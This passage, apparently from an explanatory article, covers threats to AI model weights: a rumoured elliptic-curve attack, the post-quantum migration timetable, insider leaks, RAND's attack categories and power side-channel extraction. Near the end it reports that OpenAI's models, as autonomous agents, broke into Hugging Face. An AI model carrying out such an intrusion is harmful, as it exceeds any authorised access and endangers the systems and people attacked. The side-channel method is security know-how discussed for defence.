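The most specific account is a rumour, reported in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026), of a new attack that would cut the security of elliptic-curve keys, measured in bits, by a third. A 256-bit key would then offer about 85 bits of security instead of 128, so breaking it would take several trillion times less work. Cook roughly estimates that the energy for each attack would cost between $10 million and $1 billion. A 384-bit key would still have 128 bits of security.

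If the rumour is true, it matters more for weights than Shor's algorithm does, because the attacker wouldn't have to wait. They could decrypt a transfer from last month while the model was still one of the best available. But each connection normally uses a fresh key, so the attacker would have to pay for a new attack on each one. At around $100 million, the middle of Cook's range, decrypting one transfer would cost about as much as GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The attacker would also need to be fairly sure they had recorded the right transfer.

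### Replacing the cryptography

In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on structured lattices, and November's quantum algorithm is far too slow to threaten them in practice. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in both, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses their models found don't affect either standard. CIRG advises organisations to keep switching, since waiting would mean relying for longer on older systems that a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources.

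CIRG also recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. A common one runs X25519 and ML-KEM side by side and mixes the results into a single key, so an attacker has to break both. The NSA previously opposed hybrids, according to Valsorda, but now allows this one because it is the most widely available.

| Who | What has to change | When |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
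| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems, with critical ones earlier | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal government | All systems | 2030 |
| UK organisations | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 brought the US federal deadline for switching to quantum-resistant encryption forward from 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own switch to take several more years. The NCSC hasn't changed its timetable, but Whitehouse said its deadlines "aren't optional". He added that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of UK internet traffic.

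Transfers of weights should be among the easier things to protect. The same company usually controls both ends, so it can change the key exchange without waiting for customers or web browsers. It could even avoid public-key cryptography by delivering AES keys to each data centre by hand. Neither measure protects files that an attacker has already recorded, because encrypting the company's copies again doesn't change the encryption on the attacker's copy.

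Signatures take longer to replace, because a system that accepts both old and new signatures is only as secure as the old ones. Valsorda makes this point about websites and servers, and it also applies to model files. Where ML-DSA isn't yet available, the NSA's stopgaps are P-384 and RSA with 3,072-bit keys. Attestation may take the longest to change, because its signing keys depend on secrets built into the processors. A software update may not be able to change the signature scheme, so a data centre might have to wait until it replaces the hardware.

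### Theft without a quantum computer

A model can't normally run while its weights are encrypted, so some program must have permission to request the key. An intruder who takes over that program, or the account of an employee with the same permission, gets the weights without breaking any encryption.

The best-known leaks needed even less skill. In February 2023, Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA models with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked online, and Mistral's chief executive said the leaker was an employee of a customer with early access. Stronger encryption would not have prevented either leak, because the people who leaked the files were allowed to have them.

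*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack weights and judges how feasible each one is for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded governments. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* lists the report's nine categories, starting with running unauthorised code on the company's machines and using stolen credentials. The first category includes attacks on software flaws that have a fix nobody has installed. The report also defines five levels of security. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes the RAND report's recommended measures as preliminary benchmarks.

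A quantum computer would help with very few of those 38. For most attackers, bribing an employee or finding an unpatched server would be cheaper and would get them the current model instead of an old one.

One advantage of harvesting over an intrusion is that the eavesdropper records a transfer the company itself makes, while an intruder has to get a terabyte out of the building unnoticed. At 10 megabits per second, slow enough to hide in ordinary traffic, that takes more than nine days. Companies can make intrusions harder by limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold weights, but those limits don't stop someone from recording traffic on a cable between data centres.

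AI is also making intrusions easier. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the largest public host of model files. Hugging Face said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, according to DW. Most models on the site are already public, so the incident is mainly a sign of what AI intruders can now do. The following month, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Speaking about encryption, Rob Forbes, a security officer at the IT supplier SHI, said that with AI's speed and scale, "I don't necessarily need quantum" (Alspach, *Why AI Could Threaten Encryption Before Quantum Computing*, 2026).

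Someone with access to the hardware can sometimes measure the weights while the model runs. When a chip multiplies an input by a weight, the power it uses depends slightly on their bits. The attacker records the power use for many known inputs, predicts how the power would vary for each of the 256 possible values of an 8-bit weight, keeps the value whose predictions best fit the measurements, and repeats this for the next weight. If the eight weights of the two-unit network from the earlier sections were 8-bit numbers, this would take 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses. Grover's algorithm would need about 2³² rounds to search all the combinations.

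Power use is one side channel, an unintended signal that reveals what a device is computing. Potluri and Koushanfar consider hardware attacks many orders of magnitude more powerful than attacks that use only a network's answers, because hardware attacks reveal what happens inside each layer. However, 64 per cent of the studies they surveyed concern chips that do one operation at a time, such as those in fitness trackers. Far fewer researchers have attacked the processors that run large language models, which do thousands of multiplications at once and produce overlapping signals. Confidential computing doesn't necessarily stop these attacks, since the chip still has to decrypt the weights to multiply by them.

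A competitor may not need the weights if it can learn how a company trained them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this kind of knowledge, which is spread across source code, documents and people's heads. Someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation, which no encryption, post-quantum or otherwise, would prevent.
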